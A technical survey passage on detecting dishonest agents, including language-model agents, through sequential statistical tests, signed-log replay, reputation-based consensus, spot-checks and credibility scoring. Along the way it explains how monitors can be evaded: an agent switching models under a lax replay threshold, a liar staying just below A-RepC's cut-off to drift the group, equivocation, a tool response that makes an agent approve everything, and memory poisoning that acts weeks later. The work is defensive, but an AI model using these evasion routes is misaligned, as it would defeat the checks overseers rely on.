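Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, developed a test for language-model agents that drops the lower threshold and limits false alarms over a whole run. After every action, another model scores the agent's work so far, and the test computes a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one. They designed it to catch failing agents, but the same method could compare Byzantine agents with honest ones. By Ville's inequality,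 if an agent is honest and the likelihood ratio is exactly right, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the run lasts. For a 0.1% limit, the threshold is 1,000. In the school trial simulation, tests of this family with a 5% limit gave false positives only about 2% of the time across the 100 looks, but they were less able to detect real effects.

Since the exact ratio is unknown in practice, Sadhuka and colleagues estimate it from past runs labelled as successes or failures. A few hundred runs were enough in their experiments. They then set the threshold using the highest estimated ratio in each run from a separate batch of successful runs. Keeping the false alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 successful runs, and keeping it below 0.1% requires about 3,000.

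Setting the threshold this way requires only examples of honest behaviour. An attacker with a new strategy can escape detection by making the estimated ratio unreliable, but can't cause more false accusations unless the attack also changes how honest agents score. Replacing the honest agents' underlying model could also change their scores, and the designers would then have to collect new honest runs.

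## Proving misbehaviour from signed logs: PeerReview

Any statistical test will accuse some honest agents. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that declares an agent faulty only on evidence that every other agent can check. Each agent keeps a log that it cannot secretly alter, and other agents rerun its program on the inputs in the log. If the rerun produces messages that differ from those the agent sent, the agent did not follow its program.

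PeerReview was designed for computers that belong to organisations with no particular reason to trust one another. It was tried on a network filesystem, a peer-to-peer email system and a system for distributing data to many recipients. The paper calls agents "nodes", and its "correct" and "faulty" nodes correspond to honest and Byzantine agents.

### From signed message to verdict

PeerReview uses two standard cryptographic tools, digital signatures and hash functions. Only the holder of a private key can produce a signature with it, but anyone can check the signature. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

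Every agent numbers and logs each message it sends or receives. It also computes a hash for each entry, using the hash of the entry before:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

Here sₖ is the entry's number, tₖ its type (such as "sent" or "received"), cₖ its content, and ‖ joins the items end to end. If an agent later rewrites entry 5, the hash of entry 5 and every hash after it change.

The sender attaches an authenticator to each message. This is a signed statement that a given entry in the sender's log has a given hash. The recipient checks the signature, logs the message and sends back an acknowledgement with its own authenticator. Each side then has proof that the other logged the exchange, and each is committed to everything earlier in its log. An agent can't invent a message from someone else, because the log entry for a received message must include the sender's authenticator.

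Each agent has witnesses, which are other agents assigned to check it. Agents forward the authenticators they receive to the signer's witnesses. From time to time a witness asks the agent for its log entries and checks that their hashes match the authenticators. The witness then starts a reference copy of the agent's program from a saved snapshot, feeds it the logged inputs and compares the outputs with the log. This comparison works only if the program is deterministic, meaning the same state and inputs always produce the same outputs. If the outputs differ, the witness can send the log segment and the authenticator to any other agent, which can repeat the check without trusting the witness.

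PeerReview labels an agent "exposed" if there is proof that it misbehaved, "suspected" if it has failed to acknowledge a message or answer a witness's request, and "trusted" otherwise. A suspected agent can clear itself by replying, but exposure is permanent.

PeerReview requires that an agent or at least one of its witnesses be honest. Guaranteeing this in a group of 1,000 agents, of which up to 20% may be Byzantine, takes 200 witnesses per agent. Message traffic then grows with the square of the group's size, which limits PeerReview to a few hundred agents. Designers who accept a small risk need only nine witnesses per agent in the same group, which by the paper's formula keeps the chance that any agent has only Byzantine witnesses below 0.1%.

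### Catching an agent that contradicts itself

Equivocation means giving different peers contradictory messages. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, agent B has 10 units of storage to lend. Agent A asks for 8 and B grants them. Agent C then asks for 5. B should make C wait because only 2 units are left, but it grants all 5. A and C each see a proper request followed by a proper reply, although B has promised 13 units and has only 10.

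B can try to hide this by keeping two logs. In one, entry 1 is A's request and entry 2 is the grant of 8. In the other, entry 1 is C's request and entry 2 is the grant of 5. Either log would pass a replay. But A and C hold B's signatures on different hashes for entry 2, and both forward them to B's witnesses. An honest agent has only one log, so the two signatures prove that B is Byzantine.

Suppose B avoids the clash by numbering the grant to C as entry 4. A witness then asks for the log from entry 2 to entry 4. B can't produce a stretch of log that starts at the hash A holds and ends at the hash C holds, because it built the two logs separately. If B sends any other log, the hashes don't match and the witness exposes it. If B refuses to answer, it remains suspected. B's last option is to put both grants in a single log. The hashes then match, but the replay fails because the reference program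 would not grant 5 units with 2 left.

If C is B's accomplice, it might not forward B's authenticator to B's witnesses. C's witnesses would still find the authenticator in C's log and pass it on to B's witnesses. If B and C both leave the exchange out of their logs, nobody can discover it. Haeberlen and colleagues consider this of little practical importance because, as far as honest agents can see, B and C are behaving correctly. That seems right for storage, but two agents that secretly share confidential documents can do harm without sending an honest agent a wrong message.

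### Completeness and accuracy

Chandra and Toueg had earlier described failure detectors by two properties, completeness and accuracy, in work on computers that fail only by crashing. Malkhi and Reiter (1997) introduced a detector for Byzantine failures that could wrongly accuse a correct process or clear a faulty one.

PeerReview defines completeness and accuracy more strictly. Completeness means that every honest agent eventually and permanently suspects any agent that never acknowledges an honest agent's message. It also means that if an agent breaks the protocol in a way that affects an honest agent, every honest agent eventually exposes or permanently suspects at least one of the faulty agents involved, which may be an accomplice that passed on the effects. Accuracy means that no honest agent permanently suspects or ever exposes another honest agent.

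The false alarm rate for exposure is therefore zero, and its precision is 100% however rare Byzantine agents are. These guarantees depend on the system's assumptions. If someone steals an honest agent's key, or the reference copy differs from the program the agent was supposed to run, there could be apparent proof against that agent. The completeness guarantee also sets no deadline for detection, and PeerReview detects a fault only after it has affected an honest agent. Haeberlen and colleagues note that detecting faults afterwards isn't enough when the harm is irreversible, as when a cash machine pays out money.

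### Which faults leave proof behind

*Byzantine Fault Detectors for Solving Consensus* (Kihlstrom, Moser and Melliar-Smith, 2003) divides Byzantine faults into detectable and non-detectable ones. *A Time-Free Byzantine Failure Detector for Dynamic Networks* (Greve, Santos de Lima and colleagues) summarises the scheme. Among the detectable faults, an agent commits an omission fault if it does not send a message its algorithm requires. It commits a commission fault if it sends a message the algorithm does not allow, or sends different versions of a message that should be the same for everyone. Non-detectable faults are either unobservable, as when an agent passes on a different value from the one its user typed in, or undiagnosable, as when a bad message has no signature to show who sent it.

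Haeberlen and Kuznetsov use a similar division and prove that no detector can handle faults outside the omission and commission classes. Their proof compares a run in which every agent is honest with a run in which one agent is faulty but which looks identical to the honest agents. Because a detector has the same information in both runs, it cannot be both complete, which requires accusing somebody in the faulty run, and accurate, which requires accusing nobody in the honest run.

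| Fault | Example | What honest agents can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | B promises 13 units out of 10 | Proof against B |
| Omission | An agent never replies | Suspicion, which a late reply removes |
| Ambiguous | A total is impossible, but any of several agents could be responsible | That someone is faulty, but not who |
| Non-observable | An agent misreports what its user typed | Nothing |

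Better records can change which row a fault belongs in. In Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's example, K could not tell whether D, F or H was to blame for the impossible total of 23. With PeerReview's logs, D would have to produce the signed numbers that F and H sent it. If F signed 18 and H signed 5, F is exposed, because 18 is over the limit of 10. If they signed 7 and 5, D is exposed, because its program would have reported 12.

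Nobody can produce a self-contained proof that an agent omitted a message, because the message may still arrive. If the designers know the longest time that delivery and processing can take, an agent that misses the deadline is certainly faulty. Without such a limit, detecting omissions also takes more messages than detecting commission faults. For each message in the original system, honest agents may have to send f + 2 messages to detect commission faults and 3f + 4 to detect omissions, where f is the maximum number of Byzantine agents. If f is 3, that is 5 messages for commission faults and 13 for omissions.

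A false report about the outside world may not break any rule. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. The station's program takes a wind reading and sends it on, so a log with a false reading replays without a mismatch. Exposing the lie requires outside information, such as a satellite image or reports from nearby stations, and comparing stations means relying on consensus deviation again, with all its errors. Similarly, if a storage network lets members choose how much space to contribute, a member that contributes none breaks no rule. Replay can catch that member only if the designers set a minimum.

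### Why language-model agents are hard to replay

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the software usually picks a token partly at random. A witness can reproduce the random choices if it knows the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, but the scores can still vary between runs.

The variation comes from rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with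 random choice switched off, produced 80 different outputs.

If PeerReview's witnesses replayed such an agent and required identical text, they would expose honest agents and break the accuracy guarantee. If they accepted approximate matches, some dishonest agents could escape detection. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) found that agents writing code reproduced their output exactly, but it had to lower the required character-match score to 0.10 for agents writing prose. Outputs from different providers' models scored 0.114 on average. The paper describes this score as well below the threshold, but 0.114 is slightly above 0.10, so an agent that secretly switched models could often pass.

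A designer can instead record each model reply and replay only the ordinary code around it, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does to investigate failed runs. That is enough for debugging, but a dishonest agent could log its own text as the model's. If the model runs on a separate server that signs its replies, the agent can't forge them. A witness can then check everything the agent did with the replies, but it still has to trust the server.

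### Making model outputs reproducible

Engineers have made some progress on removing the variation itself. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab released code that performs the arithmetic in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the code produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B but cut the server's throughput by about 61.5%. Developers of the serving software SGLang later reduced the loss to about 34%. In *LLM-42* (2026), the server instead generates text at normal speed, recomputes it under fixed conditions and rolls back any tokens that differ.

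If outputs can be reproduced exactly, a witness can settle a dispute by checking whether two outputs are equal. *EigenAI* (2026) builds a verification service on this principle, and warns that even one bit of variation would make honest disagreement hard to distinguish from dishonesty.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and another widely used system, vLLM, and showed that batch size is only one source of variation. One test is especially relevant to auditing because an agent generates its answer token by token, while a witness can save time by feeding the finished answer through the model in one pass. The two methods should give identical scores at every position, but on the model Gemma3-4B none of the four deterministic set-ups did so consistently, and the best matched at 192 of 384 positions. Many of those differences may be too small to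 change a word, but a witness that required identical scores would reject honest work.

Qin and colleagues built Vosti, an engine that matched at all 384 positions and in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also gave a machine-checked proof that scheduling, batching and reuse of stored results do not affect its scores. The guarantee covers a single graphics processor with a fixed model and software configuration, so a witness would need the same set-up as the agent. Vosti is also slower than ordinary serving software.

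Karvonen and colleagues accept some variation and measure it. In the sampling method they study, the software adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier that knows the seed adds the same noise, then calculates how far the claimed token's total falls below the highest. Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "approve" and 7.30 for "reject", and the agent claims the model chose "reject". Rounding could explain the gap of 0.01. If the total for "reject" were 4.10, the gap would be 3.21, and rounding would be a very unlikely explanation.

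In experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the method could identify a model compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly, while subtler changes took thousands of tokens. It needs a threshold based on honest runs, so its result is a statistical judgement with a false alarm rate, which is weaker than PeerReview's proof. Averaging over many tokens also works better for detecting a provider that always runs the wrong model than an agent that changes one word. To catch a single change from "approve" to "reject", a witness should probably look at the largest gap instead of the average.

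Karvonen and colleagues also explain why a record of the model's internal activity is not enough. A cheat could write any text, run the real model over it and submit the resulting activity, which would match perfectly even though the model hadn't generated the text. Both kinds of check require the model's weights, so if the owner keeps the weights private, the owner would have to run the audit.

### What a matching replay leaves open

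Exact replay would catch some of the language-model agents that are hardest to identify from their messages. If the witness used the prompt the designers had assigned, an agent with a hidden prompt to prevent agreement would fail the replay as soon as the hidden prompt changed its output. Lee and colleagues' adversary, which passes off a weaker model's answers as its own, would fail a replay on the assigned model.

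A match does not show that an answer is right. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine returning only zeros would be perfectly deterministic. If a model misreads a table in a company filing, an exact replay will repeat the error.

A match between the replay and the log also doesn't show that the input was sound. Paul and Nandy's compliance agent approved all requests after a tool response instructed it to, and a faithful replay would do the same. PeerReview would therefore still classify the agent as trusted. The agent's log would at least contain the malicious response, and the tool's signature if the tool took part in the protocol, so an investigator could trace the instruction to its source.

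Tracing an attack is harder when its effects are delayed. Chu describes a document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory during a routine web search and affects its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session. A witness that starts from a recent snapshot would load the corrupted memory, so the replay would match the log. The document would be in a much older part of the log. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months, so it might still be there, but someone would have to read it and recognise it as an attack.

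## Tracking distance from the group's median: A-RepC

PeerReview needs each agent's program and a log of its inputs, but sensors, clocks and robots often have only the numbers sent by their neighbours, the agents they can communicate with directly. In a typical consensus algorithm, every agent starts with a number, such as a temperature reading, and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours' values. If all agents follow the rule and the network is connected, their values converge. But if one agent never changes its value, all the others will eventually converge to that value.

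An agent can protect itself by ignoring extreme values or by recording which neighbours send them, but only the second approach can identify a Byzantine agent.

### Discarding extreme values: W-MSR

*Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (Zhang and Sundaram, 2011) introduced the Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (W-MSR) algorithm. Each agent assumes that at most f of its neighbours are Byzantine. In every round, it discards the f highest of its neighbours' values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than f. It does the same with the lowest values below its own, then averages the rest with its own value.

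Suppose an agent holds the value 10, f is 1, and its five neighbours report 10, 11, 9, 10 and 30. It discards 30, which came from a Byzantine agent, and 9, which came from an honest one. With equal weights, its new value is the average of its own 10 and the remaining 10, 11 and 10, or 10.25. W-MSR doesn't identify anyone, because the discarded neighbours can change from round to round and it keeps no record of them.

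Trimming does limit the damage if f is correct. Any Byzantine value that survives the trimming then lies within the range of the honest values, so the honest agents stay within their starting range. To guarantee that they also agree, Zhang and Sundaram require the network to be (2f + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group.

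In a less robust network, W-MSR can fail even when every agent is honest. Zhang and Sundaram describe two groups in which each agent is connected to everyone in its own group but to only f members of the other. If one group starts at 0 and the other at 1, each agent discards every value it receives from the other group, and the groups never agree.

Agents that exchange lists of numbers, such as map coordinates, can apply W-MSR to each coordinate separately, but the guarantee is weaker. If three honest robots start at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), W-MSR keeps them inside the square that encloses those points, but they could still end up near (10, 10), well outside the triangle those points form.

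### How A-RepC keeps a record

Huang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds*, propose an algorithm called A-RepC, short for adaptive reputation-based consensus. It doesn't need a value for f. In each round t, every honest agent i does the following:

1. It takes the median of its neighbours' reports, separately for each coordinate.
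2. For each neighbour j, it finds the discrepancy lᵢⱼ(t), which is the largest difference in any coordinate between j's report and the median.
3. It adds the discrepancy to a discounted total: Lᵢⱼ(t) = λLᵢⱼ(t − 1) + lᵢⱼ(t).
4. It converts the totals into weights that add up to 1: pᵢ(t) = sparsemax(−ηLᵢ(t)).
5. It moves part of the way to the weighted average of the reports: xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α)xᵢ(t) + α Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(t)xⱼ(t).

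The forgetting factor λ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how long old discrepancies count. The parameter η sets how sharply the weights respond to the totals, and α sets how far the agent moves in each round.

A neighbour's weight is its reputation. Softmax, the usual function for turning scores into weights, gives every neighbour a positive weight, however bad its record. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) introduced sparsemax, which can give a weight of exactly zero. It subtracts a threshold τ from every score, replaces negative results with zero, and chooses τ so that the results add up to 1. A-RepC uses sparsemax, so it can exclude a neighbour completely, and a weight of zero flags that neighbour as suspect.

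### One round by hand

Suppose the same five neighbours report 10, 11, 9, 10 and 30 in the first round, and η is 0.1. The median is 10.

| Report | Discrepancy | Score (−η × total) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 11 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 20 | −2 | 0 |

The four highest scores add up to −0.2. τ must be −0.3 for their weights to add up to 1. The fifth score is below −0.3, so its weight is zero. The weighted average of the reports is 10. If the agent holds the value 12 and α is 0.3, it moves to 11.4. The plain average of the five reports is 14, and using it would have moved the agent to 12.6, away from the honest agents.

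If the Byzantine agent reports 12 instead of 30, its score is only −0.2. The threshold is −0.28, and the weights are 0.28, 0.18, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.08. The Byzantine agent keeps 8% of the weight because its report is only slightly further from the median than two of the honest reports.

The running total can expose the liar in the next round. Suppose λ is 0.8, the honest neighbours have all settled on 10, and the liar reports 12 again. The liar's total rises to 0.8 × 2 + 2 = 3.6, while the totals of the neighbours that reported 11 and 9 fall to 0.8, so the liar's weight is now zero.

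Forgetting also lets an excluded agent return. Suppose the neighbour that reported 30 is honest but had a bad initial reading, and then reports 10 like everyone else. Its total of 20 shrinks by a fifth each round. With four other neighbours in agreement, the cut-off for exclusion is a total of 2.5, so the neighbour regains some weight after ten rounds, as would a Byzantine agent that behaved well for that long.

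### Conditions for rejecting a Byzantine agent

Huang and colleagues assume that each honest agent has more honest neighbours than Byzantine ones, and that the honest agents form a connected network among themselves. The first assumption keeps each coordinate of the median within the range of honest agents' values. It also rules out colluding majorities, which defeat any comparison with the group.

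Suppose the honest agents converge, and from some round on, every report from a Byzantine neighbour differs from the honest average by at least γ in some coordinate. The honest agents' totals then shrink to zero, while a Byzantine agent's total approaches at least γ + λγ + λ²γ + …, which equals γ/(1 − λ). Huang and colleagues prove that every Byzantine neighbour's weight eventually reaches zero and stays there if

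γ > (1 − λ)/(ηd)

where d is the smallest number of honest neighbours that any honest agent has. In the example worked by hand, the threshold is 0.2/(0.1 × 4), or 0.5.

The threshold can be much higher in practice. In their first experiment, Huang and colleagues used λ = 0.8 and η = 0.001. If d is 5, the threshold is 0.2/0.005, or 40, so A-RepC isn't guaranteed to reject deviations of up to 40. That is a fifth of the range of the agents' starting values, which ran from −100 to 100. A larger η would lower the threshold but also penalise honest agents more for their initial disagreements. The right η also depends on the units, because A-RepC doesn't divide discrepancies by a measure of normal spread such as the median absolute deviation.

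The rejection condition assumes that the honest agents converge. A separate convergence theorem in the paper shows only that, if Byzantine messages have a bounded size and η is small enough, the differences between honest agents eventually stay within some bound.

The two results can't be used together. The convergence theorem's constants imply that any η small enough for the theorem puts the rejection threshold above the greatest distance a Byzantine message could be from the honest average. A corollary that guarantees exact agreement needs both a small η and a large separation, so it never applies when an honest agent has a Byzantine neighbour. In the first experiment, η was more than 50 times too large for the convergence theorem. The evidence that A-RepC can both reach agreement and identify Byzantine agents therefore comes only from the experiments.

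### Fixed values among sixty agents

The first experiment had 50 honest agents and 10 Byzantine ones, each with four numbers drawn at random between −100 and 100. The Byzantine agents never changed their numbers. Huang and colleagues compared A-RepC with W-MSR and three other algorithms.

*A Discrete-time Reputation-based Resilient Consensus Algorithm for Synchronous or Asynchronous Communications* (Ramos, Silvestre and Silvestre, 2021) introduced RepC, the reputation method from which A-RepC takes its name. In RepC, an agent scores each neighbour by the average distance between that neighbour's value and the other values the agent can see. It then rescales the scores so that the best neighbour gets 1 and the f-th lowest distinct score becomes 0. A neighbour whose rescaled score is 0 or less gets a tiny weight that shrinks every round.

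*Resilient Consensus via Weight Learning and Its Application in Fault-Tolerant Clock Synchronization* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces the weight learning algorithm (WLA). Each agent treats its own value as the true one and gives a neighbour whose value is at distance D from it a reward of e^(−θD), where θ is a constant. A neighbour's credibility is the product of all its rewards so far, with older rewards counting as much as recent ones.

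The last algorithm, ADRC, computes a "centerpoint", which stays within the region spanned by the honest agents' positions if few enough neighbours are Byzantine.

All five algorithms reached agreement at similar speeds and stayed close to the honest agents' initial average, but they differed in how well they distinguished Byzantine neighbours from honest ones. A-RepC reduced the Byzantine agents' weights to zero and gave honest neighbours nearly equal weights. W-MSR and ADRC did not identify any Byzantine agents. WLA reduced the Byzantine agents' influence, but its weights for honest neighbours stayed uneven because their initial differences continued to affect the weights.

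RepC identified some Byzantine agents but also distorted the reputations of honest ones, even where an agent had no Byzantine neighbours. Its formula causes this distortion. For example, if an agent's value is 10, its four honest neighbours have values of 10, 11, 9 and 10, and f is 1, the neighbours at 11 and 9 tie for the lowest score and lose almost all their weight. Ramos and colleagues prove that RepC produces no false positives, but the proof covers only long-run reputations and assumes that each attacker's value settles.

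A Byzantine agent that sends a fixed random value is easy to detect. With a threshold of 40 and an honest average near zero, it escapes the rejection guarantee only if all four of its numbers lie between about −40 and 40, which happens about 2.6% of the time. With one number instead of four, this would happen 40% of the time, so the extra dimensions make such an attacker easier to catch.

### Mixed attacks on a Wi-Fi network

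The second experiment used ten real devices on a Wi-Fi network: eight Raspberry Pi computers, a laptop and a desktop. Each held 20 numbers. Six of the ten were Byzantine, which A-RepC's assumptions allow as long as each honest device has an honest majority among its own neighbours.

Two of the Byzantine devices sent new random numbers every round. The other four sent each neighbour's previous values back to it, but added 100 to the first number once every ten rounds. Huang and colleagues left out ADRC because its approximate versions would have needed at least 22 or 1,765 neighbours per device in 20 dimensions.

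A-RepC converged close to the honest devices' initial average and gave the Byzantine neighbours zero weight. W-MSR, RepC and WLA all diverged.

W-MSR failed because Huang and colleagues had set f to 1, while one honest device had two Byzantine neighbours. If both sent high values, the device would discard only the higher one. Setting f to 2 would have let the device discard both, but the four honest devices were too few to meet the robustness condition for that setting, so W-MSR still could not have guaranteed agreement.

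RepC had the same problem with f. It also performed badly on two honest devices that each had at most one Byzantine neighbour, because it doesn't carry evidence over from one round to the next. An attacker that echoes a device's own values for nine rounds looks like a good neighbour in those rounds, whatever it sent in the tenth.

WLA has a memory, but the attackers exploited its reference point. Each device compares its neighbours with itself, so a neighbour that echoes the device's values gets a nearly perfect reward. With θ = 0.001, as in the experiment, an honest neighbour that still differs by 100 gets a reward of only about 0.90. The four echoing attackers therefore received the largest weights in the early rounds, and those weights then fell only slowly. Hou and colleagues designed WLA for random and intermittent faults, and explicitly left attackers that adapt to avoid detection for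 future work.

The experiment shows that A-RepC can handle attacks that defeat the other three at these settings. It is weaker evidence of how the four methods would compare if W-MSR and RepC had been given the right f.

A-RepC's results also depended on its own settings. Huang and colleagues raised λ to 29/30, so a discrepancy took about 20 rounds to lose half its weight, compared with about three at 0.8. Suppose the honest devices have already agreed, and one of them has three honest neighbours and one echoing attacker. With η at 0.002, the device excludes the attacker once its total discrepancy reaches about 167. The attacker's first jump adds 100, of which about 71 remains ten rounds later, so a second jump then raises the total to 171 and the attacker is excluded. If it jumped only once every 100 rounds, its total would never exceed about 103, and it would have about 9% of the weight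 each time.

### Staying close to the median

In both experiments, every Byzantine agent sent values far from the group at least some of the time. An attacker that knows the algorithm can stay closer. Zhang and Sundaram describe such an attack on consensus rules that accept any value within a fixed distance. The attacker waits until the others have nearly converged, then sends values just inside the limit, slowly shifting the others' values. A-RepC appears vulnerable to this attack because its cut-off doesn't shrink to zero as the honest agents converge.

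Suppose five honest agents and one liar can all communicate, with η at 0.1, λ at 0.8 and α at 0.3. The honest agents have agreed on 10, and the liar always reports 0.25 more than their current value. The liar's discounted total settles at 0.25/0.2, or 1.25, which is half the cut-off of 2.5. The liar keeps 10% of the weight and moves every honest agent up by 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.0075, in each round. After 1,000 rounds, the honest agents are at 17.5. They still agree perfectly, and the median has moved with them, so the liar looks no more suspicious than at the start.

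W-MSR with f set to 1 would have discarded the liar's value every time and stayed at 10. It doesn't identify Byzantine agents, but when f is correct it protects against this attack better than an algorithm that does.

Detecting the liar requires a reference other than the median. *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (2025) checks neighbours' behaviour against the control protocol they are supposed to follow. In *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025), Akgün, Aydın and colleagues use noisy evidence of trustworthiness that agents obtain separately from the reported values. They prove that the chance of misclassifying a neighbour falls over time, even if attackers vary how often they attack. Huang and colleagues point out that this requires evidence that differs statistically between honest and malicious agents.

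### Misbehaviour that no observer can detect

Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, studied how much an observer inside a network could discover if it knew every connection and every averaging weight. They consider linear consensus, in which the weights are fixed, and represent misbehaviour as an unknown input added to the normal update:

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

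The vector x holds all the agents' values, the matrix A holds the weights, B marks which agents are misbehaving, and u is what they add. Each agent sends the same value to all its neighbours, so the model excludes equivocation. The observer sees only its neighbours' values.

An input is undetectable if the observer could have seen the same values in a network where every agent behaved correctly but some started from different values. It is unidentifiable if a different set of misbehaving agents could have produced the same observations.

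An undetectable input can occur with three agents in a line: an observer at one end, a relay in the middle, and a third agent at the other end. The observer and the relay start at 0, and the third agent starts at 30. The relay should average all three values equally and move to 10, but it subtracts the third agent's contribution in every round and stays at 0. The observer sees only zeros, as it would if the relay were honest and the third agent had started at 0.

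The relay can do this because it controls the only path between the other two. A network's connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network, and for the line it is 1. In general, if the number of misbehaving agents equals the connectivity, they may surround part of the network and hide it in the same way.

Identifying misbehaving agents can require more connections than detecting that something is wrong. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) gives an example in which an agent learns a distant agent's value through two relays, and the relays report different values. The agent can detect the conflict, but it would need a third independent path to identify which relay's report is false.

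Pasqualetti and colleagues distinguish faulty agents, which fail independently and know nothing about the network's state, from malicious agents, which know everything and may collude. Formally, they call agents malicious if their input is unidentifiable and faulty otherwise.

| Task, with k misbehaving agents | Connectivity needed |
|---|---|
| Detect that someone is misbehaving | k + 1 |
| Identify faulty agents | k + 1 |
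| Identify malicious agents | 2k + 1 |

With three misbehaving agents, for example, the network needs a connectivity of four if they are faulty and seven if they are malicious. These levels are enough for almost every choice of averaging weights. In the exceptions, an arbitrarily small change to the weights restores the result.

Such an observer can catch some attacks that a comparison with the median misses. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that if a flock of robots already agrees on a velocity, no single robot can change that velocity without being detected. The same kind of check could catch the liar that stays 0.25 above the group, because an agent that followed the update rule would move towards the others.

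The drawback is that Pasqualetti and colleagues' complete identification procedure requires every agent to know the whole network and test every group of k + 1 suspects. With 60 agents, of which up to three may be misbehaving, each agent has to test 455,126 groups. They also offer a method that takes less computation and uses only local knowledge of the network, but it detects only deviations above a threshold.

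Even full connectivity doesn't expose an agent that lies about its initial value and then follows the rule. If ten agents have equal influence and one starts at 70 instead of its true reading of 20, the final average is wrong by 5. Ramos and colleagues exclude this attack from their model. Pasqualetti and colleagues suggest that an observer who knows the plausible range of initial values could reconstruct each agent's initial value and reject any outside that range. A false value inside the range would still go unnoticed.

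## Scoring language-model agents on their past contributions

A-RepC bases reputation on distance from the group's median, so a dishonest agent that slowly shifts the whole group keeps a good reputation. A system can avoid this by scoring agents against answers already known to be right. Volunteer-computing researchers worked out how to do this long before teams of language-model agents existed.

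### Spot-checks with known answers

In volunteer computing, a central machine (the master) divides a large calculation into pieces and sends them to volunteers' computers. SETI@home, for example, used hundreds of thousands of machines to search radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Some volunteers may be saboteurs who return false results. The master can send each piece to several volunteers and wait for matching results, but this at least doubles the total computation.

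Sarmenta (2002), in *Sabotage-tolerance mechanisms for volunteer computing systems*, addressed this with credibility-based fault tolerance, which combines voting with spot-checks. The master occasionally sends a piece whose correct result it already knows. If a worker gets it wrong, the master discards all that worker's earlier results and, if possible, bans it. A worker that has passed k checks has this credibility:

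credibility = 1 − f / ((1 − f) × k × e)

Here f is the assumed share of saboteurs and e is about 2.718. The formula gives a lower limit on the chance that the worker's result is right. This limit holds for any fixed rate of cheating, because a saboteur that cheats often is unlikely to pass k checks and one that cheats rarely returns few wrong results.

If 20% of workers are saboteurs, a worker that has passed six checks has a credibility of 1 − 0.25/(6 × 2.718), or 98.5%. If the project requires 99.9%, the master sends the same piece to a second worker. Suppose that worker has the same credibility and returns the same result. If saboteurs act independently, the result's credibility is 0.985² / (0.985² + 0.015²), or about 99.98%, and the master accepts it. Without the second worker, the first would have needed to pass 92 checks to reach 99.9%.

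Sarmenta simulated 200 workers, a fifth of them saboteurs, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*. To reduce the error rate to one in a million, majority voting would have slowed the computation by a factor of more than 32, while the credibility method slowed it by a factor of about three. Spot-checks also work without an honest majority. In a simulation where 70% of workers were saboteurs, spot-checks and bans alone kept the error rate to about 4.5%.

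### Measuring an agent's contribution

Volunteers work separately, so the master knows who produced each result. In a team of language-model agents that talk to one another, an agent can also do harm by persuading others. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, try to account for this. Every agent starts with a credibility score of, for example, 0.5, and the system handles each question as follows:

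1. The agents draft answers, exchange messages and submit final answers.
2. A coordinator combines the answers, giving more weight to agents with higher credibility.
3. A judge, which is another language model, gives the team's answer a reward between −1 and 1. If a reference answer is available, the judge compares the two.
4. The system estimates each agent's contribution to the team's answer. The contributions add up to 1.
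5. It updates each agent's score: new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward).

The learning rate η sets how fast scores change. Contribution measures influence, whether good or bad, so an agent that talks the team into a wrong answer has a high contribution and loses credibility.

The coordinator can turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, take an average of the lists weighted by the agents' credibility scores, and choose the answer closest to that average. Alternatively, the coordinator can be a language model that receives the scores with the answers. Ebrahimi and colleagues assume this model is trustworthy.

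When agents don't communicate, each agent's contribution is its Shapley value, a game-theory measure of its share of the team's reward. This is the average change in reward when the agent joins the team, taken over every order in which the agents could join. Suppose agent A gives the right answer, while B and C give the same wrong one. The reward is 1 if the majority is right, −1 if it is wrong, and 0 for a tie or an empty team. A raises the reward by 1 if it joins first or second and doesn't change it if it joins last, so its Shapley value is 2/3. B and C each get −5/6.

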